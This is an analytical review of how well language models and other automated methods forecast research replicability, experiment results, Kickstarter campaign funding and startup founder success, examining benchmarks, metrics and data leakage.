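| | Round 1 (October 2025) | Round 2 (November 2025 to January 2026) | Round 3 (April to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
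| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), every team did better than random numbers but worse than a constant 50% forecast. Forecasters get scores like this when they are confident but uninformed. Suppose a team gives half the claims 70% and the other half 30%, and half of each group replicates. Its calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04, its resolution is zero, and its Brier score is 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%. The teams' forecasts were close to this pattern, since claims replicated about half the time whatever probability the teams had given them, and the median AUC was 0.53.

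The Center then released the first-round outcomes for training, and seven new teams joined. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that in the second round the median AUC rose to 0.66 and the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. It also reports that the best models had matched or outperformed earlier efforts to predict these claims, depending on which claims are compared. The new training data probably contributed to the gain, because both rounds used claims from SCORE and a model could learn patterns particular to that collection.

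The third round supports this reading, since performance slipped when the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. The top-rated claims still replicated about twice as often as the bottom-rated ones, so the models kept most of their ability to rank claims. But they were poorly calibrated, and far fewer of the top-rated claims replicated than the teams' stated probabilities implied.

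The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to nine points higher than the new one. But if forecasts are otherwise well calibrated, raising all of them by ten points adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the Brier score. This would move a team from 0.245 to 0.255, which is worse than the baseline, but it would not account for the several much worse scores in that round. Overconfidence in the highest forecasts adds more to the score. If a team gives claims a 90% chance and only 60% of them replicate, the calibration error for those claims is 0.3², or 0.09. With 41 claims, some of the miscalibration may also be due to chance.

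The Center would consider automated forecasts a workable aid to research evaluation if their Brier scores were consistently below 0.20, a 20% improvement on the baseline. If half of all claims replicate, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could score about 0.20 by sorting the claims into two equal groups with replication rates of 72% and 28%. Expert markets fell short of this target, scoring 0.220 on the 70 studies that Vu and Faridani examined and 0.22 on the 28 classic experiments, though both sets differ from the Challenge's claims.

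The scores measure automated forecasting in general, and it remains unclear how much they show about language models. The Center for Open Science said that the first-round entries might have included language models, agents built on them, or other machine-learning methods, and its reports on the three rounds do not specify which methods each entry used. The Center requires teams to publish descriptions of their methods once the Challenge ends, which should settle the question. It also promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated forecasts, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

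### Simulating the participants

Some researchers have language models take part in an experiment, and forecast that its effect will replicate if the simulated participants show it. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried this on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in which nine of the 14 had replicated. In one of these studies, more people said they would travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a cheap item than on an expensive one.

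The team gave the study questions to GPT-4o and three small open models, collected 1,000 sets of answers for each set-up, and ran the same statistical test as the human replication. They repeated this at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At low temperatures, the simulated participants gave almost identical answers, so small differences produced very large effect sizes. One reached 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. At the highest temperature, two of the models produced usable answers for only five studies.

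Saynova and colleagues highlight an F1 score of 0.77 from the open model Mistral 7B. F1 combines the share of studies marked replicable that did replicate with the share of replicable studies that the model found. The result is weaker than it sounds, because marking every study as replicable would score about 0.78. At the temperature that produced this score, Mistral completed 11 studies and was right on eight, while marking all 11 as replicable would have been right on seven. The score was also the highest among the 13 combinations of model and temperature that produced usable answers for at least ten studies. Two other combinations scored 0.80, but on only five studies each.

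A positive result from the simulation seems informative. When a model reproduced an effect, people had usually reproduced it too, and Llama 3 never reproduced an effect that people had not. But the models missed many real effects, so failing to reproduce an effect in simulation is only weak evidence against it. Some of the successes may also come from memory, since these experiments are well known and the Many Labs 2 results came out in 2018, years before the models.

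### Forecasting what an experiment will find

Language models are much better at forecasting the result of an experiment than at forecasting whether a published result will replicate. In BrainBench, an early demonstration from 2024, models distinguished the real findings of neuroscience studies from altered versions more accurately than neuroscientists did.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to economics. They collected 276 field experiments, which test an intervention in real life instead of in a laboratory, from leading economics journals. They used Claude to extract 1,261 conclusions and write two false versions of each. If the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions were that vouchers increase it and that there was no relationship. GPT then read a description of the experiment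 and picked one of the three. It was right 78% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

This figure should be discounted somewhat. Published conclusions rarely report that nothing happened, so a model could get about half the answers right by ignoring that option and guessing between the other two. Many of the experiments were also old and prominent enough that descriptions of them may have been in the model's training data. The model was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%, and it had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Asking it repeatedly corrects few errors because it tends to give the same wrong answer.

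More recent work has moved from single answers to simulated groups. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments from 2022 with GPT-4o in place of people. The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described as losses instead of gains, whether they read hostile intent into a costly accident, and whether they mark down a proposal because an adversary made it. The original study had 760 people deciding alone, 406 groups of equals, and 365 groups in which a leader decided after hearing advisers. The simulation used one agent for each group member, with a profile based on the original survey. The agents discussed the case in a shared chat and then decided privately.

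The simulated groups' effects pointed in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. Four of the six matched on a stricter test that also considers whether each effect was statistically significant. Results for individuals deciding alone matched on the stricter test in all three experiments, in one case because neither people nor models showed a clear effect. The human results were public more than a year before GPT-4o's stated training cutoff, so recall is possible here too.

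The simulations were much worse at predicting the size of effects and which people would respond most. Zhu and colleagues added simulated answers to a small human sample to see if this improved the estimated effect. With a quarter of the human data, it reduced the average error from 0.086 to 0.085. When the human sample was unrepresentative, it made the estimate worse on average. In tests of who responds most, the simulated and human results agreed in 91 of 108 cases, but in all 91 neither showed a significant difference, so the simulations recovered none of the differences that people did show.

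Predicting replications differs from predicting new experiments because published claims have already passed through a filter. Before an experiment, a forecaster can use its knowledge of people and institutions to rule out unlikely results. By the time a claim is published, researchers have chosen a hypothesis they found plausible, the data have supported it, and reviewers have found it believable. Almost 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 SCORE papers were statistically significant. Most claims that would have looked wrong to a knowledgeable reader have dropped out, so general knowledge is less useful for telling the remaining ones apart. The filter may even favour some weak claims, if reviewers accept thinner evidence for surprising results, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest.

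The main uncertainty is the size of the effect. In SCORE, 40% of the replicated papers showed no significant effect the second time, and only 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern. A model that could predict the direction of every true effect would therefore catch few of the failures. It would also need to predict when an effect is a third as large as the paper reports, or close to zero, and models are weakest at predicting size. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions before their test because earlier work had found magnitudes hard to predict.

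Some of the evidence about an effect's size is in the paper, mainly in the p-value and the sample size, which is why a formula can predict replication as well as a prediction market can. Other evidence often goes unreported, such as how many analyses the researchers tried before choosing one. New data would reveal more than a closer reading of the paper, and language models may eventually help produce it. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 39 studies and found that they could design and run the analysis for a replication but struggled to find the new data it needed.

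## A live forecasting contest on Kickstarter projects

Csaszar and colleagues had language models, experts and a crowd judge the same 30 Kickstarter campaigns while fundraising was still open. Six of the campaigns raised less than $100, and 11 reached their funding goal. Kickstarter seems to filter pitches far less than reviewers filter research, so strong and hopeless pitches appear side by side. General knowledge should therefore be more useful here than for predicting which published findings will replicate, because reviewers have already removed many doubtful claims.

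### How the contest worked

Csaszar and colleagues selected the 30 live campaigns in Kickstarter's Technology category that were closing soonest, counting only US projects with a goal of at least $10,000. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into a summary of about 500 words, under fixed headings such as the problem, the development status and the risks. The forecasts were made between 31 October and 2 November 2025. Two campaigns closed during that period, on 1 November, but this probably mattered little because the summaries contained no names to look up.

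Nineteen models each ranked the 30 projects by comparing every pair twice, which took 870 comparisons per model. This format limits the effect of a model's errors. One odd verdict changes only one of a project's 58 results, and if a model tends to favour the pitch it reads first, every project gets that advantage 29 times.

The crowd consisted of 346 US managers recruited through the website Prolific, who each judged three pairs. The three experts were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. They received the summaries on paper and ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI tools or search engines. Each earned $400, and the most accurate earned another $400.

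### Models against people

The table gives three scores. Value capture is the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects, divided by the money raised by the five that raised the most.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly | Value capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best expert | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Crowd of 346 managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
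| Weakest expert | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, except for the smallest, GPT-5 nano, which did much worse. The average rank correlation across all 19 models was 0.51, slightly higher than the best expert's. With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance, and both the crowd and the weakest expert scored below that.

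The best human's pairwise accuracy was 67% in the paper's detailed results, about 12 percentage points below Gemini's. That figure fits better with a rank correlation of 0.45 than the lower one often reported. The paper's discussion gives about 60%, and three in five appears in two university summaries, Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, and NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*

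### Gadgets and apps

Of the 30 projects on the published list, 13 were physical products, such as a vacuum cleaner and a carpet-cleaning robot, and 17 were apps, software or websites. The physical products raised 95% of the money and took the top eight places. In the 221 pairs that compared a physical product with an app, software or website, the physical product raised more 192 times. A forecaster who always picked the physical product, and chose at random when both projects were of the same type, would have ordered about 69% of all pairs correctly. The rank correlation would have averaged about 0.54, higher than the best expert's.

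The rule also worked on new campaigns, which matters because a rule like this is easy to spot once the results are known. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the contest, with models only, on 26 campaigns that closed between late November and mid-December 2025. The rule would have ordered about 67% of pairs correctly, with a rank correlation of about 0.50. The strongest models had higher correlations, about 0.69 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and about 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several weaker models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek's chat model, scored between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as the rule.

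The best models must therefore have used more than the type of product. If Gemini did as well as the rule on the mixed pairs in the first contest, it must have been right on about 71% of the remaining pairs, where the rule is no help. The experts had the same summaries, but none of them did as well as the rule, which is based only on whether a product is a physical object.

Scores were generally lower in the second contest, partly because more campaigns raised similar amounts. Eight of the 26 campaigns raised less than $100, and in 15% of pairs the totals were within $100 of each other, compared with 5% in the first contest. Ordering such pairs correctly is mostly luck and matters little to an investor.

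### Finding the biggest winners

An investor who can back only five projects needs those five to include the largest successes. The crowd did this far better than you would expect from its rank correlation. Its top five captured 85% of the available money, compared with 50% for the best expert's. Csaszar and colleagues explain that the crowd made most of its mistakes on mediocre projects, while the expert left some of the most valuable projects out of the top five.

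Eleven models and the crowd scored above 83% on value capture, and everyone else scored below 50%. The gap arose because two campaigns, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, together raised 78% of the top five's money. A forecaster who included both could not score below 78%, and one who missed either could not score above 67%. The score therefore depends mostly on whether a forecaster picked these two projects. That matters to an investor who can make only a few picks, but two projects are too few to establish that the crowd is better at finding winners than the expert.

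Whether DeepSeek's reasoning model beat its chat model also depended on the measure. The reasoning model captured more of the money (89% against 83%), but the chat model had the better rank correlation. xAI's Grok 4 Fast did much better on both measures when it reasoned before answering, with a value capture of 89% against 42% without reasoning.

### Combining forecasts

Combining forecasts often improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel out, but only one of the combinations that Csaszar and colleagues tested beat Gemini alone. They combined forecasters by putting each one's scores on a common scale and adding them. Gemini alone had a rank correlation of 0.74. Gemini with GPT-5 mini reached 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini with the best expert reached 0.67, and the three best models together reached about 0.69. Larger groups, including all the models,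 all the humans and everyone at once, also did worse than Gemini alone.

Language models make many of the same errors, which limits what averaging can do. The rankings from the larger GPT-5 versions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with one another. Three of these versions are the same model at different reasoning settings, so their similar scores are closer to one result than to several. Running one model repeatedly has the same problem. If n forecasts have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth about

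n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Ten runs with r = 0.9 are worth 10/9.1, or about 1.1. When the team ran four of the weaker models ten times each on the second set of campaigns, three improved by between 0.02 and 0.07, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Averaging repeated scores helped more in the research quality tests, where single runs gave many articles the same grade. Here the 870 comparisons already separate the projects.

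Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgment makes a good model's forecasts worse. The warning is sound for the averages they tested, but it relies on hindsight, because they compare each combination with the model that turned out to be best. Nobody knew on 2 November which one that would be. Past results are only a rough guide, since the models' rankings in the two contests had a correlation of 0.54, and GPT-5 mini's score fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Someone choosing among models without a track record might still do better by averaging several than by picking one.

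*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested having people work with a language model, which is different from averaging finished forecasts. In the experiment, 348 people judged which of two startups would be more successful. Some used a language model, and some had limited time. Using the model changed which factors people considered and left them feeling more overloaded with information, but it did not significantly change their accuracy. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that such help closes the gap between people and the best models.

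### Why model size was a poor guide

Google's Gemma 3 did better with 4 billion parameters than with 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 did slightly better with 8 billion than with 70 billion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked near the bottom of the models, although both were among the strongest on most general tests.

Chance probably explains much of this, since 30 projects can reveal only large differences between models. Of the 253 comparisons between two forecasters, only 96 showed a significant difference, even at the lenient 10% level. The rule about physical products may also contribute, because a small model that has learned that gadgets raise more than apps could already do about as well as the average model, and a stronger model gains an advantage only by judging projects within each type. Csaszar and colleagues do not explain Claude's low ranking. Models from one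 family tend to make similar choices, so a shared preference for certain kinds of projects could have lowered both Claude models' rankings, but nobody has tested this.

The team also compared the models' forecasting performance with their scores on three standard tests. Only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, was significantly linked to forecasting performance. A model that scored one standard deviation higher on it had a rank correlation about 0.08 higher, or 0.15 higher after adjusting for the other two tests. Csaszar and colleagues infer that forecasting depends more on deep reasoning across subjects than on knowing facts. The evidence for this is limited, because the analysis covers only 19 models, several of them near copies, and the team itself calls it exploratory. The inference also does not explain the Claude models' results, since both scored at least twice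 as high on the exam as the small Gemma and Llama models.

### How firm the comparison with people is

To test the gap between Gemini and the best expert, the team resampled the 30 projects 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated both scores each time. The gap of 0.29 had a p-value of 0.063, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The gap of 0.55 between Gemini and the crowd had a p-value of 0.001. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the expert was the best of only three, and the top score in a larger group benefits more from luck. But Gemini stayed near the top in the second contest, so its first result was probably not just luck.

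Three experts are too few to represent professional investors, and their scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 under identical conditions. A panel of 30 might well include someone who scores above 0.45, but that person would be hard to identify beforehand. The second contest had no human forecasters, so the comparison with people depends on one set of 30 projects. INFORMS's *Strategy Science 2026 Session Program* (2026) includes an abstract of the study from a May conference, with the same numbers. No other team appears to have repeated the human comparison by early December.

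The crowd's low score is also weak evidence about what managers can do, mainly because of the conditions they worked under. They had about 15 minutes to read six summaries of about 500 words each and write three short analyses. The consent form also promised bonuses for accuracy but defined accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which rewarded managers for guessing what others would say. The small number of votes was less of a problem. The 346 managers cast about 1,040 votes, or 1.2 for each of the 870 comparisons, but each project still appeared in about 69 votes.

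The summaries may have favoured models over people. They replaced the photographs, videos and prices that Kickstarter backers see with text in a regular format, which suits a language model. A person may judge a gadget's appeal largely by its looks. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, so they may also have emphasised what GPT-5 models find persuasive, although a Google model got the top score. The summaries also left out how much each project had raised so far, which backers can see during a campaign. *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark on startup funding, cites research by Ethan Mollick showing that early momentum strongly predicts a campaign's final success. A person with access to the live page might therefore do much better than these experts did.

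Money pledged over a few weeks is also a narrow measure of success. Kickstarter collects pledges only if a campaign reaches its goal, but the contest counted them either way. HumaneCheck, an app that rates products on animal welfare, had $13,172 in pledges towards a goal of $25,000. It ranked above ToolKaiser, which passed its $10,000 goal with $12,869. The total also does not show whether backers received the product or the company survived.

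### Prediction, theory and strategy

Csaszar and colleagues argue that people forecast poorly because they can take in only so much information and judge it inconsistently, and that language models are less limited in both respects. They suggest using models as a first filter wherever many standardised proposals need ranking, such as in venture scouting or research and development. They do not claim that machines have mastered strategy. Forecasting has no recognised world champion to beat, and Csaszar told Smelser that the result is not yet a "chess moment" like the computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov.

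Critics such as Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, reply that good strategy comes from theories about what could work, and that predictions from past data cannot supply them. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate published by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), Felin repeats the argument and asks readers to imagine a language model trained on all the scientific text written up to 1633. Asked about Galileo's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, the model would answer that it is wrong, because most of that text contradicts it. A founder with a truly new kind of business is in a similar position to Galileo, since the evidence that the business works will exist only after someone has tried it.

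McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, suggests that this happens because language models favour patterns that are common in their training text and so give little weight to unusual ideas. McBride concludes that they currently cannot make breakthroughs in science or strategy. AI systems have since solved long-open problems in mathematics, so the claim about science no longer holds, and the one about strategy looks less certain.

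In the debate, Csaszar answers that people also learn only from the past, and that software can search through far more combinations of ideas than a person can. Karim Lakhani, a Harvard professor, adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, as when the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier work on flight. He also thinks AI should be compared with fallible human experts, since no strategist reasons perfectly about causes.

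The Kickstarter results count against Felin's strong claim that a language model can offer nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of how people have talked about it. The best models ordered nearly four in five pairs of new projects correctly. But a weaker form of the objection still stands, because much of that accuracy could come from familiar patterns, such as gadgets raising more than apps. Csaszar and colleagues accept this, noting that Kickstarter offers standardised information and quick results that depend on many consumers, and that a new business model in a young industry might be much harder to judge.

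The introduction to the journal issue that carried the debate, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, clarifies the disagreement by dividing strategy into four levels. For the donation app, the first level is to forecast how much the campaign will raise. The second is to estimate what would happen if its makers changed something familiar, such as the 1% fee. The third is to ask how the app would do with an approach borrowed from another industry, and the fourth is to invent a new way of giving that nobody has tried. The contest tested only the first level. AI's performance is easy to measure in crowdfunding, and the introduction predicts that organisations will hand decisions to AI first where they can measure its performance, even if the reasoning involved is shallow.

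A 2025 study by Bonelli, which Felin cites, shows what the weaker objection could mean in practice. Venture capital investors who adopted machine learning and other predictive tools moved towards startups that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the unusual companies that turn into rare, very large successes. The tools were not necessarily language models, and the Kickstarter models did find the two largest campaigns more often than not. But a popular vacuum cleaner is much less unusual than the companies Felin has in mind.

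Katila and colleagues found a similar split among 981 technology startups in a Beijing competition, according to their abstract in the INFORMS programme. They compared scores from GPT-4o and DeepSeek with those of five human experts per startup. The models were better at predicting growth, measured by job postings, while the experts were better at predicting innovation, measured by patents.

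## Picking startup founders from their profiles

A startup can take eight to twelve years to be sold for a large sum or listed on a stock market, so tests of startup forecasts mostly use old companies, whose outcomes may be in a language model's training data. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve this by disguising the founders in its 9,000 profiles, most of whom started companies in the United States between 2010 and 2018. The model is given one founder's education and career before the company existed, along with the company's industry, and predicts whether the founder will succeed. The profiles don't describe the product or the business plan.

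A founder counts as successful if their company was sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. A founder counts as unsuccessful if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and, eight years after its founding, had not been sold, gone public or raised substantial further funding. Of the founders in the dataset, 810 (9%) were successful. The true rate among startups at this stage is about 1.9%, but Chen and colleagues included a larger share of successful founders to make the scores more stable.

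The definitions leave out companies between success and failure, such as a startup that raised $60 million and sold for $200 million. This makes successes and failures easier to tell apart, as it did with the conference papers in the citation tests.

### Disguising the founders

Removing names from profiles is not enough to keep a model from identifying the founders. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 searched the web and identified a founder in under two minutes from a profile without names. The profile mentioned jobs at a consumer genomics company worth over $3 billion and at a startup that had sold for more than $150 million.

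Chen and colleagues therefore also removed company names, places and exact dates. They replaced each university with its QS world ranking, job dates with ranges such as "4-5 years", and the prices of earlier company sales with ranges such as $15 million to $50 million. They merged 314 industry labels into 61 groups.

To test the disguise, two models tried to name 300 successful founders, who are the easiest to recognise. From the original profiles with the names removed, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17.2% of the founders offline and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.0% with web search. From the final, disguised profiles, they identified 1.3% and 15.1%. Giving the exact university rank did not help the models, apparently because they looked it up in current rankings, which had changed.

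The disguise also made the forecasts much worse. With only the founder's name hidden, o3 found 20.6% of the successful founders, compared with 7.0% in the final format. Some of the gap comes from useful career detail that the disguise removed, but Chen and colleagues suspect that most of it comes from o3 recalling the founders. Tests that hide only founders' names may therefore overstate how well a model can forecast.

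### What F0.5 rewards

Precision is the share of the founders a model picks who did succeed. Recall is the share of all successful founders that the model picks. The benchmark combines them into one score:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, the same score is 1.25 × hits / (1.25 × hits + 0.25 × missed successes + wrong picks). One wrong pick therefore lowers the score as much as four missed successes. This weighting reflects the view that investors lose more by pursuing a bad founder than by overlooking a good one, whom they may still meet some other way.

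The last column of the table converts each precision to a market where 1.9% of founders succeed, by a method explained below.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Precision at a 1.9% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 21.2% | 7.6% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
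| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 19.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 22.1% |

At these rates, across the six groups of 1,500 profiles, GPT-4o picked 449 founders and was right about 131, while GPT-5 picked 64 and was right about 35. Calculated from these counts, GPT-5's score is 1.25 × 35 / (1.25 × 35 + 0.25 × 775 + 29), or about 16%. The 775 successes it missed lower the score far more than its 29 wrong picks.

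*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher precision for GPT-5, 59.0%, with the same F0.5 of 16.2%. It doesn't report recall, but the F0.5 formula puts it at 0.25 × 0.59 × 0.162 / (1.25 × 0.59 − 0.162), or about 4.2%. So GPT-5 finds about one in 24 successful founders, and most of the few it picks do succeed.

F0.5 is a questionable guide to which model is best. Picking every founder would score 11.0%, and DeepSeek-V3 scores barely higher despite having the highest precision of any model. The models answered only yes or no, so the score depends partly on how readily each one says yes. A fund that could back 64 founders would do better with GPT-5's list, which contains 35 successes, than with 64 names drawn at random from GPT-4o's, which would contain about 19.

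Leakage also affects short lists more. If GPT-5 recognised 1.3% of the successful founders, as DeepSeek-R1 did offline, that would be about 10 people, a large part of 35 correct picks. Chen and colleagues read the models' reasoning for one unusually easy group of profiles and found no founders' names, so leakage may contribute less than this.

### From the benchmark to the market

Precision depends on how rare success is. The benchmark has about 10.1 failures for every success, and the market has about 51.6, or 5.1 times as many. If a model picks the same share of successes and the same share of failures in both, it makes 5.1 times as many wrong picks per correct pick in the market. GPT-5's precision on the benchmark is 59.0%, so 100 picks contain 59 successes and 41 failures. In the market, those 59 successes would come with about 209 failures, for a precision of 59/268, or 22%.

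Using the ratio to the base rate instead would understate the model, because the highest possible ratio is 11.1 at a base rate of 9% but 52.6 at 1.9%. GPT-5's 59.0% is 6.6 times the benchmark's 9%, and 6.6 × 1.9% is only 12.5%.

The abstract of *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) overstates its classifier's advantage by describing it as roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund. The figure seems to come from dividing the classifier's precision on the benchmark, 25.1%, by the market's success rate, 1.9%. Adjusted to the market's success rate, that precision falls to about 6.2%, or 3.2 times the market rate.

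One direct check supports the conversion. *Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 8,204 founders, of whom 1.9% had succeeded. The model's precision was 7.9%, close to the 7.6% that the conversion predicts.

Chen and colleagues put the precision of Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds startups in large batches, at 3.2%, or 1.7 times the market rate. For top-tier venture firms it is 5.6%, or 2.9 times. Six of the nine models beat the top-tier firms after conversion, GPT-5 by a factor of three to four. But the models and the investors did different jobs:

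- Investors choose among the founders who approach them, and the best founders can turn them down. A model can pick anyone in the file.
- Y Combinator backs about 200 companies in a batch. Its precision on its few favourites might be much higher, and that would be the fairer comparison with GPT-5's 64 picks out of 9,000.
- In the real market, the companies missing from the benchmark count as wrong picks. Their founders probably resemble the successful ones more than the clear failures do, so the models' converted precision is too high.
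- The models were trained after these companies had grown or failed, and may know which industries did well. The investors had to guess.

Some differences favour the investors. They could meet the founders and study the product, and their money and advice may have caused some of the successes credited to their judgment.

### Questions, policies, features and code

Several teams have tried to improve on asking a model directly whether a founder will succeed. Griffin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a checklist. They showed it 20 founders at a time, usually half of them successful, and asked for ten yes/no questions that could separate the two groups, such as "Has the founder held a C-level position in a previous startup?" After 25 rounds they had 240 usable questions, only 62 of them clearly distinct. The model then answered the questions for every founder. The final checklist typically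 had eight questions, and a founder needed at least six yeses to be picked. The method resembles a forest of decision trees in which each tree uses one question and has one vote.

The checklist had a precision of 10.3% and a recall of 8.0%. When o3 was asked directly, with four examples in the prompt, it had a lower precision of 7.7% but a higher recall of 19.6%. The difference in F0.5 was well within what chance could produce. Replacing eight of the questions with ones written by a partner at a venture firm raised precision to 16.4%, but the data contained only 158 successes, so this gain could also be due to chance. Weighting the questions by statistical estimation did no better than counting them equally, and did worse when the data contained few successes. The checklist's clearest advantage is that an investor can read and change it.

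In *Policy Induction*, Mu, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) had a model write its criteria as a short policy in plain English. The model revised the policy after each new example, and the program kept whichever version scored best. On one test set with a 9% success rate, GPT-4o-mini's F0.5 rose from 16.0% without a policy to 44.6% with the best one. On seven other test sets, its F0.5 with the same policy averaged 29.8%. Mu and colleagues also tested a policy written by o3 at a realistic 1.96% success rate, and report an average precision of 40.5%. That average comes from four test sets, where precision ranged from 25% to 60% and 24 of 66 picks were correct in total.

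These results are probably too high, because Mu and colleagues hid little more than the names of founders and companies. One early policy also recommended founders with more than 500 LinkedIn connections, which a founder may well gain after the company becomes famous.

Kumar, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction*, had a language model turn the profiles of 10,825 founders into 63 features, such as a rating from 0 to 4 of how well a founder's skills fit the startup. Ordinary classifiers then combined these features into a prediction. Precision was 10.3 times the base rate, with a recall of 36%. On one of the three test subsets, precision fell from 10.4 to 4.6 times the base rate when the team removed the features the language model had made.

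About 8% of the founders succeeded, so 10.3 times the base rate means a precision above 80%. No other method here comes close to that at such a high recall. Kumar and colleagues also report predicting startups' total funding to within 4%, which is hard to believe for companies at this stage unless the error is on a logarithmic scale. The most likely explanation is that the profiles contained information from after the outcome, and the paper describes no test for this.

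Mahesh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read 120 profiles and write 30 rules as computer code. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has sold a company or taken one public before. The code runs on every profile without calling GPT-5.2 again, so it is cheap and always gives the same answer for the same profile. A statistical model combines the rules that pass a significance test. In a second round, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 where the rules had failed and had it write 30 more.

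The paper's abstract says that this outperforms GPT-4o, but the reported precision is higher (37.5% against 30.0%) while the F0.5 is slightly lower (25.0% against 25.7%). The final precision of 37.5% and recall of 16.3% would give an F0.5 of about 30%, not 25.0%, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong. The team chose the rules using all 4,500 public profiles, including those later used for scoring, which may have raised the results a little.

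| Method | Successes among test founders | F0.5 | F0.5 of plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 1.9% | 9.7% | 8.8% (o3) |
| Checklist with eight investor questions | 1.9% | 12.5% | 8.8% (o3) |
| Plain-English policy, average of eight test sets | 9.1% | 31.7% | 26.3% (o3, one test set) |
| Rules as code, first round | 9% | 27.7% | 25.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Rules as code, second round | 9% | 25.0% | 25.7% (GPT-4o) |
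| Classifier without a language model | 9% | 24.6% | 25.7% (GPT-4o) |

Scores at success rates of 1.9% and 9% are not comparable, because picking every founder scores 2.4% at the first rate and 11.0% at the second. Within each setting, the gains over a good model's direct prediction are small, except for the policy's gain, where leakage is a serious concern.

### How much a career can predict

An earlier exit, meaning the sale or listing of a previous company, is the strongest common signal in these profiles. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) found that 22.8% of founders with one exit succeeded again, as did 60.0% of those with two, against 8.5% of those with none. The counts in that paper and in Mahesh and colleagues' imply that 142 of the 4,500 public profiles have an earlier exit, and that 39 of these founders succeeded. A rule that picks all 142 has a precision of 27.5%, a recall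 of 9.6% and an F0.5 of 20.0%. GPT-4o-mini's results on the full benchmark are almost the same (29.5%, 10.1% and 21.2%), so it may have done little more than look for exits.

The rule misses the roughly 90% of successful founders who had no earlier exit, and Ihlamur could find little that set them apart. More than 120 experiments with different classifiers levelled off at about the same score, and the final model had an F0.5 of 28.1% on the private half of the benchmark. Adding features that Claude Haiku extracted from the written profiles did not help, because the benchmark's text comes from the same database fields the classifier already used. Ihlamur concludes that better forecasts need other information, such as the quality of the idea or the timing. The limit is a little less firm than Ihlamur suggests, because the paper also lists two leaderboard entries with higher scores, 34.0% and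 36.6%.

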